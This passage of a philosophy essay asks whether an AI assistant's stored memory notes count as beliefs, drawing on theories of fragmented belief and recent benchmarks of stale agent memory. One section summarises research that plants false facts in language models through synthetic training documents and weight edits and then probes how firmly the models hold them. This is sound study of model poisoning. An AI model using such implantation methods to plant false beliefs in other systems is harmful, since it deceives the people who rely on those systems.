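Weiskopf writes that beliefs are not "inertly stored, waiting to be retrieved", because processes modify and sometimes remove them even in storage. This is a claim about psychology, and the museum example doesn't establish it. Suppose someone asks Inga, a week after the demolition, whether the museum café makes a good latte, and she answers that the café has gone. Her memory of the café may have changed as soon as she heard the news, or it may have stayed the same until the question brought both the memory and the news to mind and she put them together. Her answer would be the same either way, and so would her reactions to purple hair and old phone numbers.

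Psychologists who study memory allow that when new information conflicts with what a person already knows, she may either update the existing knowledge or store the new information as a separate memory, which keeps the old one available in case it becomes relevant again. If she stores it separately, her memory contains something like notes 3 and 4 side by side.

Suppose that someone who has just moved house gives her old address when asked, even though she believes that she has moved. Perhaps she still has her old belief about her address alongside the new one, and the question happened to call up the old one. But she may instead have updated her belief on time and kept only the habit of saying the old address.

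Some experimental evidence suggests that information can keep influencing people who have reason to reject it. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* describes a study by Gilbert and colleagues (1993) in which people read a fictional police report, including details that the experimenters had labelled as false, and recommended a prison sentence. The paper reports that participants under mental load recommended longer sentences when the false details made the crime look worse and shorter ones when the details excused it. Some philosophers and psychologists conclude that people automatically believe whatever they take in, and that only rejecting it takes effort.

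In *Believe It or Not*, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) question whether the evidence supports this. In one of their experiments, they interrupted people who were learning whether statements were true or false. The interruption made people worse at remembering that a statement was false, but only if learning that it was false told them little. For example, learning that a man doesn't own a green bicycle tells you almost nothing about him, whereas learning that a shop isn't open tells you that it is shut. Hasson and colleagues therefore argue that people don't first represent a statement as true if learning that it is false is informative.

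In both experiments, a claim and the verdict on it arrive at about the same time, whereas Weiskopf is concerned with news that arrives long after the belief. The experiments are still relevant to how to correct a store. Gilbert's participants, at least when distracted, used the false details despite the label in front of them. Similarly, a designer who labels note 3 "out of date" has to make sure that the model takes the label into account when it copies out the address.

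There are also general reasons to doubt that people keep all their beliefs coherent. Stephens (2014), in *Framing the web*, says that numerous empirical studies find human belief revision falling "hopelessly short" of coherence, and that accounts in cognitive science point to hard computational limits on revising a whole body of beliefs at once. Such limits can be serious because there are so many combinations to check. A store of 10,000 notes contains 49,995,000 pairs and about 167 billion sets of three. Checking the pairs wouldn't be enough, because three notes can conflict even if any two of them are consistent. For instance, one note might record that Tom lives in Leeds, another that Ana lives in York, and a third that they are next-door neighbours.

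Some proposals distinguish beliefs by their sensitivity to evidence or by their inferential integration. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that ordinary mental states meet both conditions only imperfectly, and recommends an account of belief based on action instead. On such an account, note 3 was arguably already a belief when the assistant acted on it in July by posting a parcel.

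Weiskopf acknowledges that people are far from perfectly consistent, and claims only that new information tends to alter related beliefs in appropriate ways. Wikforss adds that when ordinary beliefs fail to interact, there is usually a familiar explanation, such as distraction or self-deception. These explanations don't apply to page 10 of Otto's notebook, which stays the same even when he is paying attention and isn't deceiving himself.

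But if many human memories also stay the same until someone recalls them, memory and notebook differ only in degree. Inga's advantage would be that the news about the demolition reliably comes to mind along with the address, so she stays at home. Otto may read the address on page 10 and never turn to the news on page 20. Both would be keeping old records and correcting them on use, but Inga would be much better at correcting them.

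### When a store's entries change

Designers of document stores can choose when revision happens. Two of the options match the two versions of the diligent Waldo, who checks his notebook either whenever he writes in it or at regular intervals. The table compares these with a store that is never revised and one where the model corrects for old information as it reads.

| When revision happens | What happens to note 3 after the news about Leeds | Whether this meets Weiskopf's condition |
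|---|---|---|
| Never | It stays as it was, next to note 4 | No |
| When the agent writes an entry | Before saving note 4, the agent looks for related notes and changes note 3 | Yes, if it reliably finds and corrects the related notes |
| In a background pass | It stays as it was until software next goes through the store | Yes, if passes are frequent enough and find the conflict |
| When the agent reads an entry | It stays as it was, but the model allows for note 4 if it sees both | Not as Weiskopf states it, since nothing changes in storage |

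Revising old notes when a new one is written has an advantage over the search that went wrong in July, because the agent can use the news itself as the query, and news often resembles what it corrects. "Tom has moved to Leeds" is a good query for finding "Tom lives at 12 Elm Street", because both are about where Tom lives. The agent could then rewrite note 3 to say that Tom lived at 12 Elm Street until June, much as Waldo's neighbours put the museum into the past tense. The July search might still return only note 3, but the model would read that Tom had left and could ask the user for his new address.

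Less direct consequences are harder to find. Another note might say that the spare key is five minutes' walk away, without mentioning that Tom has it. That note is now misleading, but it has little resemblance to the news about Leeds, just as Maya's allergy has little resemblance to satay. The software's changes also have to be appropriate, not just numerous. If the user knows two people called Tom, an agent that changes the wrong one's address makes its store worse.

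A background pass can compare notes that nobody thought to connect when writing them, and it doesn't have to be quick. Until it runs, though, the store is like Otto's notebook. With a nightly pass, note 3 would have been corrected weeks before the parcel went out, while a yearly pass would probably have been too late. Weiskopf expects a belief system to propagate changes in a timely fashion but sets no time limit. It seems reasonable to judge timeliness by whether the correction usually comes before the agent needs the information.

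Human memory may often work by revision on reading. If Inga's memory of the café stays the same until she recalls it, then on a strict reading of Weiskopf's condition, neither that memory nor note 3 counts as a belief. Counting Inga's memory as a belief means relaxing the condition, perhaps by requiring only that a correction reliably be retrieved with the record it corrects. An ordinary search doesn't ensure this, as the parcel example shows. But the agent could link notes 3 and 4 when it writes note 4, so that retrieving either one always retrieves both. The text of note 3 would stay the same, but its effect on what the agent does would change from then on. A functionalist should count that as a change in the relevant state, since she cares more about the note's role than its wording.

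A store can be active without being integrated. Clowes (2013), in *The Cognitive Integration of E-Memory*, points out that software indexes, tags and reorganises digital records, often without the user noticing, whereas a notebook leaves its records as they are. Clowes sees a partial likeness to the way new knowledge gradually affects what people already remember. One of his examples is Facebook, which ranked posts partly by how recent they were. A similar preference for recent notes would move note 4 up the assistant's rankings relative to note 3, but only because of their dates. It would push an old note about Maya's allergy down just as far, although the allergy hasn't changed. Clowes also notes that such systems may keep the original records intact while the ways of retrieving them keep changing.

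An AI agent raises a difficulty for the updating condition that Waldo doesn't, because the part of its memory that is hardest to change is inside the model. Suppose the model learned in training that the number 9 bus stops outside the station, and the agent has since saved a note saying that it no longer does. Saving the note doesn't change the model's weights, so if the search misses the note, the model will probably recommend the bus. Here the outdated information is in the weights, whereas in Waldo's case it was in his notebook. A strict updating condition would therefore disqualify much of what the model learned in training, as well as the agent's unrevised notes. Anyone who holds that the model believes what it learned in training, but that the agent doesn't believe its notes, needs a different reason for the distinction.

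## Belief in a mind that is only partly integrated

People can hold conflicting beliefs for years before noticing. Some philosophers think this is because a person can have several bodies of belief, or fragments, rather than a single system with faults in it. Each fragment is coherent within itself and guides what she does only in some circumstances. If they are right, a state can be a belief even if it can combine with only some of the subject's other beliefs, and the household assistant's notes might meet that weaker requirement.

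### Nassau Street and the railway

The best-known example comes from David Lewis's paper "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). Lewis had once believed three things that can't all be true: that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* describes how someone with these beliefs might behave. Asked which way is north, he points at right angles to the street when he is on Nassau Street, but along the tracks when he is on the train. Wherever he is, he thinks the street and the tracks are parallel, and he walks at right angles to one to reach the other.

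Egan objects that putting all three beliefs on a single inconsistent list doesn't help to explain what Lewis does. It's hard to say how a person would act if he thought Princeton had an impossible layout. He might choose directions at random or read up on unusual geometries, but Lewis does neither. In some places he acts like someone with one sensible picture of the town, and in other places like someone with a different one. Lewis himself thought his beliefs were fragmented, so that the whole body of them appeared "now as one consistent corpus, now as another".

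Frank Ramsey described belief as a map by which we steer. Egan adopts Seth Yalcin's suggestion that a person has an atlas and steers by different maps in it at different times. On this view, Lewis has two maps of Princeton. Both show the street and the railway as parallel, so that belief guides him whichever map he is using. But the street and the railway run east–west on one map and north–south on the other.

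In *The fragmented mind*, Drayson reads Lewis as dividing a person's beliefs by time, so that he never has all three at once. Robert Stalnaker, who defended a similar view in the 1980s, thought that a person could be in two stable belief states at once, each showing itself in different kinds of situation. In Egan's retelling of Stalnaker's example, Ron is an expert chess player who can't explain the game and gives his friends sincere but terrible advice about their own games. One belief state explains his moves and another explains his advice, and he is in both at the same time. So to describe a fragment, we have to say which kinds of behaviour it guides and when.

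On this view, a fragment is a body of belief if its contents fit together and it guides action in its own circumstances, meaning that the person then tends to do what would get her what she wants if the contents were true. Lewis's railway map meets both conditions, although it doesn't affect where he points when he is on Nassau Street. Egan warns functionalists not to build unity into their account of what beliefs do, because that account would then imply that people with fragmented beliefs have no beliefs.

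### Access tables

*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) begins with the telephone directories sorted by number that hackers prized in the early 1980s. These contained the same listings as ordinary directories, but a hacker could use them to find out quickly whose number he had. Human memory can be one-sided in the same way. Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If you ask how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she's the person in 23-H, but if you ask for the name of the person in 23-H, he can't produce it. Saying that Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H suggests that he could answer both questions, and denying it suggests that he could answer neither.

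Elga and Rayo describe Jack with an access table. Each row pairs an "elicitation condition", a situation in which he has to choose what to say or do, with the information immediately available to him in that situation. The row, together with what he wants, predicts what he will do. The table below is an access table for the household assistant, with a third column for the predictions.

| Circumstance | Information available from the store | Predicted behaviour |
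|---|---|---|
| The user asks what Maya is allergic to | Maya is allergic to peanuts | The assistant says "peanuts" |
| The user asks for a packed lunch for Maya | Maya is allergic to peanuts | It suggests a lunch without peanuts |
| The user asks for a satay recipe for Friday | Friday's dinner is for Maya and Tom | It writes out a recipe with peanut sauce |
| The user asks it to post Tom a parcel | Tom lives at 12 Elm Street | It sends the parcel to Elm Street |
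| The user asks whether Tom has moved | Tom has moved to Leeds | It says that he has moved to Leeds |

A single list of the assistant's beliefs would either include Maya's allergy or leave it out. If the allergy were on the list, we would expect the assistant to avoid peanuts on Friday, since it also knows who is coming and that satay contains peanuts. If it were not, we would expect the assistant to have no answer when the user asks about the allergy.

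We can't predict where the parcel will go from a list that includes both of Tom's addresses. Elga and Rayo make a similar point about two witnesses to a crime. One confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless face. The other picks beardless men and helps draw a bearded one. "Believes that he had a beard and believes that he didn't" describes both witnesses equally well. Similarly, a second assistant might have the same notes, but its search might return note 4 for parcels and note 3 for questions about whether Tom has moved. This assistant would ask for Tom's street in Leeds before posting anything, but would tell anyone who asked that Tom still lived at Elm Street.

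Even someone who denies that unretrieved notes are beliefs needs something like this table. Elga and Rayo consider the suggestion that Jack has only a memory until he recalls it, when it becomes a belief. To predict his answers, we would still have to say which questions make him recall it. So the table is compatible with both the view that the assistant believes note 1 throughout and the view that it comes to believe the note in the first two rows.

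Elga and Rayo think it is appropriate to say that someone believes something when her table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with the belief. Note 1 does fairly well by this standard, since the assistant would use it in most conversations about Maya. Tom's address does badly, since neither "the assistant believes that he lives at Elm Street" nor "the assistant believes that he lives in Leeds" predicts both the parcel and the answer about the move. Elga and Rayo reject the rule that a subject believes whatever is available in at least one row, though Stalnaker relied on a rule like it. That rule would make the assistant believe nearly everything in its store, including every passage of the boiler manual that some question would bring up, and would make Lotte believe all 37 volumes of her history.

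### Too many fragments, or too many conclusions

One can write an access table for anything, given enough rows. Elga and Rayo cite Aaron Norby's "Against Fragmentation" (2014), among other works, for the worry that such a table may only list what a subject does without explaining it. Egan adds that if we may choose a new belief state for every circumstance, no behaviour could count against the claim that beliefs were guiding it.

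The worry is particularly serious for a document store, because rewording a request can change what the search returns. A search that fetches five notes out of 10,000 has more than 800 quadrillion possible results. If every possible set of five notes counted as a fragment, calling a set a fragment would explain nothing.

Elga and Rayo reply that the circumstances should be specific enough to capture as much of the subject's rational behaviour as possible, but general enough to keep the table reasonably systematic. For the assistant, one could say that note 1 comes up when a request mentions Maya or allergies, but not when it mentions only a dish and a day. This covers many requests and predicts the results of some that nobody has made yet. A cake requested for Maya's birthday should be safe, but a Thai dinner requested for Saturday might not be if she is coming and the request doesn't mention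 her. The reply works as long as the search follows patterns like this. If small changes in wording changed the results unpredictably, the table would again be only a list of separate cases.

Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, raise a different problem. Lewis and Stalnaker represented a belief state as the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be) that the subject hasn't ruled out. She believes whatever is true in all of them. She therefore believes every logical consequence of her beliefs, however hard it is to work out. Fragmentation was supposed to make this less absurd. If someone believes in one fragment that it's raining, and in another that the match will be cancelled if it rains, she need not believe that the match will be cancelled.

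Within a single fragment, however, a person still believes everything that follows from her beliefs. Suppose someone reads a sudoku and believes, in one fragment, that the printed solution will contain these clues and obey the rules. The clues and the rules fix the number in every square. So in every world she hasn't ruled out, the solution has, say, a 7 in the top corner, and she already believes this before she starts solving the puzzle. Bjerring and Tang make the argument about sentences and rules of inference. Anyone who has a few premises and the relevant rules in one fragment also has everything that can be derived from them.

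One could reply that people never have even a few premises and the rules in the same fragment. Bjerring and Tang know of nothing in cognitive science that suggests such extreme fragmentation, and if people were that fragmented, there would be no reason to expect them to draw even obvious conclusions. One could also reply that a person may know a rule in general without recognising a particular case of it. Bjerring and Tang answer that if she understands the premises, it is unclear what could stop her from recognising the case.

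This is a strong objection to representing fragments as sets of possible worlds, but a weaker one to the idea that beliefs come in fragments. A fragment could instead be a collection of stored representations that includes only some of their consequences. Its coherence would require that conflicts within it be noticed and resolved, but not that its owner draw every conclusion. Likewise, when a search puts two notes together in an agent's context window, the model can combine them but may fail to do so.

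Drayson raises the further difficulty that if what a person grasps is relative to a fragment, her thoughts may not recombine as Evans's Generality Constraint requires. But a person's beliefs can differ between fragments while her concepts stay the same. On the train, Lewis could still entertain the thought that Nassau Street runs east–west. Likewise, with only note 2 retrieved, the assistant's model could form the sentence "Maya is allergic to peanuts", even though nothing in the context window suggests that it is true.

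### How people may store their beliefs

Elga and Rayo don't say how a mind produces its access table. They want to be able to give the same row to creatures that work in entirely different ways, which makes their tables convenient for comparing a person with a software agent. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, make the bolder claim that human memory stores beliefs in separate structures that a person can access independently. They argue against the view that a person's beliefs form a single web, in which all of them guide her reasoning at once and a change to one leads to adjustments throughout.

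On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, two conflicting beliefs trigger revision if they are in the same fragment, but may both remain if they are in different fragments. New information usually changes one fragment at a time. The same belief can also have copies in several fragments, and the beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to give up. They think this explains why people would sooner accept an expert's word that 2 + 2 isn't always 4 than that they themselves are stupid or bad.

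Some of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's evidence comes from conditioning. Suppose a dog learns in one place that a bell means food, and then hears the bell without food in another place until it stops salivating. When the dog returns to the first place, the bell makes it salivate again. Experimenters find the same effect in people. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the original association was in a fragment that stayed closed during the later training, so the training didn't change it.

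Bendaña and Mandelbaum also discuss an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), in which people read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth said there were cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started, and the sixth said there weren't. Over 90% of these participants later recalled the correction. Yet 90% of those who had seen a correction still mentioned the paint or gas when answering questions about the fire, such as what might have caused the toxic fumes. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that people had stored the claim and the correction in different fragments, and that different questions led them to retrieve different fragments.

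In a third experiment, Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people to guess quantities such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, and then to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess, especially when the second came three weeks later. If people used everything they knew each time, the second guess should add only noise. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think the two guesses drew on different fragments.

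None of these results requires separate structures. People may have mentioned the paint because they had no other explanation for the fumes. Someone who drew on a different sample of memories each time could make partly independent guesses from a single store. Bendaña and Mandelbaum say that they haven't refuted the single web, and suspect that the truth lies somewhere in between. They see no important difference between having two databases but using only one at a time and having one database but being able to search only half of it. They admit they have no idea how to tell poor organisation from a poor search.

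That admission matters for the assistant because, if fragments depend on patterns of access, its notes could be in separate fragments even though they are all in one index. But Bendaña and Mandelbaum tell readers who reserve "belief" for more respectable states to read "information" instead. So their evidence, if they interpret it correctly, shows that people store information in fragments. Showing that the isolated pieces are beliefs requires a further argument.

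### Enough integration

*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* provides such an argument by comparing what people say with what guides their actions. Ben hears that roadworks have closed the bridge on his way to work. He tells everyone he'll take the long way round, but in the morning he sets off towards the bridge. The state that sends him there is connected to his other beliefs and desires. He brings his dry cleaning because the old route passes the cleaner's, and he'll turn off for the deli if he wants a bagel. These connections count against the view that Ben believes only what he can put into words because only that is integrated with the rest of his beliefs.

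States that people can put into words are also imperfectly integrated. Someone may be unable to think of a four-letter English word ending in "eny", though she would spell "deny" correctly if asked. The paper distinguishes strong integration, with all of a person's other beliefs, from weak integration, with a sufficient number of them. States that people can put into words and states that they can't both lack strong integration, but both can be weakly integrated. So if belief requires only weak integration, a state doesn't have a special claim to be a belief because someone can put it into words.

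These cases make it reasonable to treat integration as a matter of degree. The first premise of the argument about the assistant is that a belief must be able to interact with the subject's other commitments. If that means all of them, the premise excludes many ordinary human beliefs, including Lewis's about the railway. If it means enough of them, an entry could still be a belief even if it failed to interact with the rest of the agent on one occasion. In some cases, it may be wrong to say either that the subject believes something or that it doesn't. Eric Schwitzgebel describes people who sincerely say one thing and regularly act on another as in a state of in-between belief, and the assistant may be in a similar state with regard to Tom's address.

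### Whether a store is a fragment

Wikforss accepts that people can have compartmentalized beliefs, and uses Capgras delusion as an example. A patient who believes that, say, his mother has been replaced by an impostor doesn't have the usual feeling of familiarity on seeing her, which gives him some evidence, however poor, for the delusion. He goes on to form other beliefs and act on them, though he may never report his mother missing. So the delusion responds to some evidence and interacts with some other states. Wikforss argues that the entries in Otto's notebook do neither, so they don't behave even like compartmentalized beliefs.

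Her argument seems right about the assistant's store as a whole. No process makes its 10,000 notes cohere, and there are no circumstances in which they all guide the assistant together. But a smaller group of notes might cohere and guide the assistant together. Suppose that whenever the user plans a dinner, the search returns the same five notes, including one that the table seats six and one that Tom doesn't eat pork. Then the user buys a bigger table, and the assistant adds a note that it seats eight. The next time the user plans a dinner, the search returns both notes about the table, and the model can detect the conflict and correct the old one. Over time, the group becomes coherent through use, and it guides the assistant whenever there's a dinner to plan.

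Notes 3 and 4 never get this chance if requests to post things always bring up one and questions about moving always bring up the other. They could conflict for years, like Lewis's two maps. At best they belong to different fragments, each with the other notes that usually come up alongside it. An entry that no realistic request would bring up belongs to no fragment, because it would never guide anything.

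Wikforss could object that even the dinner notes interact only in the context window, never in storage. But if Bendaña and Mandelbaum are right, beliefs in a closed fragment don't change either, so the notes could still be part of a fragment.

A better reason for doubt is that the dinner notes have no lasting connection with one another. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, people find fragments by their headings, which are usually places. Suppose you learn the word "pusillanimous" in a café called Bar Bert. You store it under "Bar Bert" with whatever else you learned there, and being reminded of one item makes the rest easier to recall. An ordinary document search has no such headings, because it compares the query with each note separately. The dinner notes come up together only because the requests are alike. If the user asks whether the oven is still under warranty, a note about the oven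 may come up with parts of the boiler manual. Lewis allowed fragments to overlap, but grouping the notes explains little if the groups change with every query.

A designer could create more stable groups by keeping one file for each person and loading the whole file whenever that person's name came up. A request to post Tom a parcel would then load notes 3 and 4 together. Bendaña and Mandelbaum speculate that in people, two fragments with conflicting contents merge if they become active at once, and the weaker belief disappears or moves elsewhere. These files might not prevent the satay recipe, because the user's request names nobody. Maya's file would stay closed unless the assistant opened the guests' files after reading note 2.

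### What a threshold would have to specify

*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* requires integration with a "sufficient number" of beliefs, and Elga and Rayo require a "sufficient portion" of the associated behaviour. Neither says how much is sufficient. Anyone who uses integration to decide whether note 1 is a belief has to say more about the number of routes by which it can affect the agent, how reliably they work, and how long they may take.

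Counting routes would be misleading, because the assistant might retrieve Note 1 for fifty different questions about Maya but never when planning a meal, where it matters most. A threshold should count only circumstances in which the information would be useful, since a belief shouldn't have to be available everywhere. Egan gives the example of a driver in New Brunswick, who doesn't need her beliefs about the streets of Baltimore. In the assistant's table, the allergy is relevant in three rows and available in two of them, but the proportion would change if we divided the rows differently. Egan doesn't think there is a straightforward way to measure how much of a subject's behaviour a fragment guides.

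Reliability is easier to measure, but measuring it for single entries can make a store look more integrated than it is. If a search finds each relevant note 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it will find both notes needed for a two-note conclusion 81% of the time. For a conclusion that needs five notes, it will find all of them only $0.9^5$, or about 59%, of the time. Integration concerns what states can do in combination, so the threshold has to apply to combinations that matter, such as Maya's allergy and the guest list.

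Whether information counts as accessible can depend on the time limit, even if the notes and the search software stay the same. Elga and Rayo count information as accessible only if it is immediately available, so Jack has no access to his neighbour's name when he is standing at her door. Given a few minutes to run through the names of people in the building, he would probably recognise hers. Likewise, the assistant would probably find the allergy if it had time for a second search. With no time limit, almost every note would count as accessible, because somebody might eventually ask the right question. For the satay recipe, a reasonable time limit would be when someone starts cooking on Friday.

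## What experiments show about stored entries in AI agents

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured some of the things that a threshold for integration would have to specify. Most of the researchers wanted to build better memory systems, not to settle what an agent believes, so their results need some interpretation. The results bear on whether information affects conclusions several steps away, whether memory systems revise old entries when new ones arrive, and what a model does with contradictory passages in the same context window.

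### Reaching conclusions several steps away

In *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues planted 24 false facts in language models and tested whether the models treated them like facts learned in training. They compared stating a fact in the prompt, editing a small part of the model's weights, and training the model further on synthetic documents that mentioned the fact. Prompting is the closest of the three to retrieval, since both put text in the context window without changing the weights.

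One of the false facts was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers then asked the model to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, without mentioning temperature. Hotter ovens presumably wear out sooner, so a model that uses the false fact should allow for more repairs. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, facts given in the prompt and facts from synthetic documents both affected estimates like this one, but facts planted by editing the weights mostly didn't.

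This is the kind of integration Stich describes, because the planted fact combines with what the model knows about ovens and budgets to produce a conclusion about something else. So if the household assistant had retrieved notes 1 and 2 together, it would probably have kept peanuts out of Friday's dinner without a reminder.

Slocum and colleagues also asked the models to criticise texts containing the planted facts, and to defend the facts in a debate against another model. Under these challenges, models became much less likely to affirm facts given in a prompt, but they continued to affirm facts learned from synthetic documents. One model trained on such documents still answered 450°F after reasoning for nearly 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting doesn't really change what a model believes.

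That conclusion treats resistance to argument as a mark of belief, which is questionable here. The planted facts were false, and the models' weights contained better information about cakes. A model that gives up the 450°F figure on reflection is responding to relevant evidence, as Weiskopf expects a believer to do. Nothing in the assistant's weights conflicts with Maya's allergy, so the test provides little evidence about how firmly the assistant would hold to a private fact it had no reason to doubt.

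The researchers also used probes, simple classifiers that sort statements into true and false based on a model's internal activity. Ordinary probes classed both prompted facts and facts from synthetic documents as true. Stricter probes, trained partly on planted facts, could identify most of the false ones. They missed some plausible events that were planted through documents and set around the time the model's original training data ended.

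In all these tests, a prompted fact was in the context window from the start. The tests therefore measure how widely an entry affects reasoning after retrieval, but they don't show whether a search would have found it.

Searching matters more in *The Context Gathering Decision Process* (Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus, 2026), which studies questions that no single passage answers. For example, "Who is the mother of the screenwriter of WarGames?" requires one passage about the film and another about the screenwriter's family. Kausik and colleagues tested four designs of search agent, all running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They compared each design's usual way of keeping track of its search with two alternatives. In one, they wiped the agent's record after every search, so that it saw only the question and the latest results. In the other, they replaced the record with a short summary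 of the facts found so far and the questions still open. A separate call to the model rewrote this summary after each search.

The table gives the scores, in percent, on a set of multi-step questions about Wikipedia.

| Agent design | How it normally keeps track | Normal | Wiped | Summary in prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRCoT | Keeps its reasoning and the passages | 14.4 | 9.0 | 25.9 |
| ReAct | Keeps its reasoning, searches and results | 29.6 | 12.2 | 36.8 |
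| MemGPT | Edits a block of notes | 31.4 | 30.6 | 34.4 |
| Iter-RetGen | Keeps no record, but searches with its last answer | 37.1 | not tested | 39.6 |

Wiping the record cut ReAct's score by more than half, although the agent could still search the same passages. To combine two entries, an agent has to keep the first one available until it finds the second. IRCoT failed to do this on the WarGames question even with its normal record. Its second search returned a passage identifying one of the screenwriters as the son of the actress Jane Greer, but by the eighth round it was discussing the screenwriters without mentioning their mothers, and it answered wrongly. A threshold for integration would therefore have to account for how long an entry stays available after retrieval, as well as how often the search finds it.

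Agents also failed because they stopped searching too early. When asked who performed at the concert on Melanie's daughter's birthday, the MemGPT agent searched once, didn't find the answer in the five passages it got back, and declared the question unanswerable. Similarly, the household assistant wrote the satay recipe after a single search.

These scores don't separate failures to find an entry from failures to use it, and Kausik and colleagues leave tests on other models to future work. The questions also make the search easier than it often is in practice. An agent asked about a screenwriter's mother can work out from the question that it needs to look up the screenwriter and then the mother, whereas a request for satay gives no hint that anyone's health is relevant.

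Kausik and colleagues call their summary a "belief state", a term from decision theory for an agent's current picture of a situation it can't fully observe. In their model, the store is part of the hidden world the agent investigates, and only the summary is part of its beliefs. This matches the view that unretrieved entries aren't beliefs, but it is a modelling choice that the experiments don't test.

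### Revising old entries

Weiskopf's condition concerns what happens to existing beliefs when new information arrives. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *STALE* with 400 invented conversation histories in which a later remark implicitly undermines an earlier one. For example, a user says he cycles to work every day and, months later, that he has just broken his leg playing basketball. In some histories, both remarks are about the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up the utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, a change in one part of the user's life affects another, as the broken leg affects the cycling.

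The researchers asked three questions about each history. The first was direct, such as whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumed the old information was still true, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third was an ordinary request that mentioned neither remark, such as one for a commuting plan for the week.

The table shows the percentage of acceptable answers for five of the systems. The first number in each cell is for remarks about the same thing, and the second is for indirect consequences.

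| System | Direct question | Question assuming the old information | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 |
| LightMem, a memory system running GPT-4o-mini | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 |
| CUPMem, the researchers' own system, running GPT-4o-mini | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 |

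The first three systems had both remarks in the context window, so their mistakes didn't come from a failed search. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the plain models, with 55.2% overall. When asked directly whether the user had moved, it nearly always answered correctly, but it usually went along with a question that assumed he hadn't. All of these models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may score higher.

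The ordinary requests come closest to the satay case, because nothing in them points to the relevant entry. LightMem did poorly on them, and Chao and colleagues traced part of the problem to its failure to update old entries when new information arrived. The system looked up the three closest existing entries, which included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of these outdated entries for updating. Together, these figures mean that it both found and marked the outdated entry in about 2% of cases. Better search would have helped a little, but the larger problem was that the system usually didn't recognize that the new information affected the old entry.

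CUPMem does more to revise old entries. When new information arrives, it searches for entries on the same subject and on subjects the information might affect, and a language model decides whether to keep each one, replace it or mark it as outdated. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Of the systems in the table, CUPMem comes closest to meeting Weiskopf's condition, but its scores on ordinary requests were much lower than on the other questions, and lower than Gemini's. Correcting a stored entry therefore didn't ensure that the correction affected what the agent did later.

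Some of the indirect conflicts are also open to dispute. In one, a user has settled into the pace of life in Portland and later finds that the dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot. Chao and colleagues take this to show that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. Experts reviewed every history, and the broken leg is a much clearer case. Still, a few of the failures may be reasonable disagreements about what can be inferred.

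*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested direct replacements, which ought to be easier, using 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as a cyclist's team. The store first receives "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". Both statements are about equally similar to a question about his current team. An ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated statement first for 53.0% of the questions, much as the assistant's search did with Tom's old address.

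Choosing the newer of the top two results raised the share of correct first results from 46.4% to 92.5%. But for 97.4% of questions, the top five results still contained both a current and an outdated statement. Overwriting the old statement avoids this, provided that the software can identify the new statement as being about the same fact. A method that matched full names ranked the current statement first 97.2% of the time, but only 16.9% of the time once later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". A method with a list of the possible short forms reached 77.6%.

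So even the simplest kind of revision depends on recognising what an entry is about and on whether anything uses the result. Murshed found that one commercial system, Graphiti, marks superseded facts as invalid when it stores new ones, but its default search ignores the marks, so they don't change the entries' role in the agent. StaleBench covers only new values for the same fact. It doesn't test whether the news about Leeds would change the note saying that the spare key is five minutes' walk away.

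### Storing degrees of confidence

An agent that overwrites an old entry assumes that the new one is right. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, argue that many observations are too ambiguous to justify this assumption. If a web service times out several times, an agent may record that the service has failed and stop using it. It then never finds out that the service was only busy. The researchers call this self-reinforcing error, because acting on the entry prevents the agent from getting the evidence that would correct it.

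Their system, BeliefMem, stores rival conclusions as separate entries, each with a probability. When an observation supports a conclusion whose probability is $p$, the new probability is

$$p'=1-(1-p)(1-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the strength of the new evidence, between 0 and 1. The system never lets the result go above 0.99. For example, evidence of strength 0.5 raises a conclusion from 0.6 to 0.8. Evidence for a rival conclusion reduces the probability to 0.25. A search returns all the rivals with their probabilities, so the agent can see that it may be worth trying the service again.

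Liao and colleagues report that BeliefMem had the best average score on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, and on ALFWorld, a set of tasks in simulated homes. They also report supporting tests of the system's parts. But Singh (2026) removed the revision step from a similar system in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, and the results suggest that an average LoCoMo score is weak evidence about revision.

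Singh's system keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as a person's employer, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. On three LoCoMo conversations, replacing this method with a rule that keeps only the latest value didn't reduce accuracy. Singh attributes this to ordinary conversations rarely containing contradictory reports from unreliable sources.

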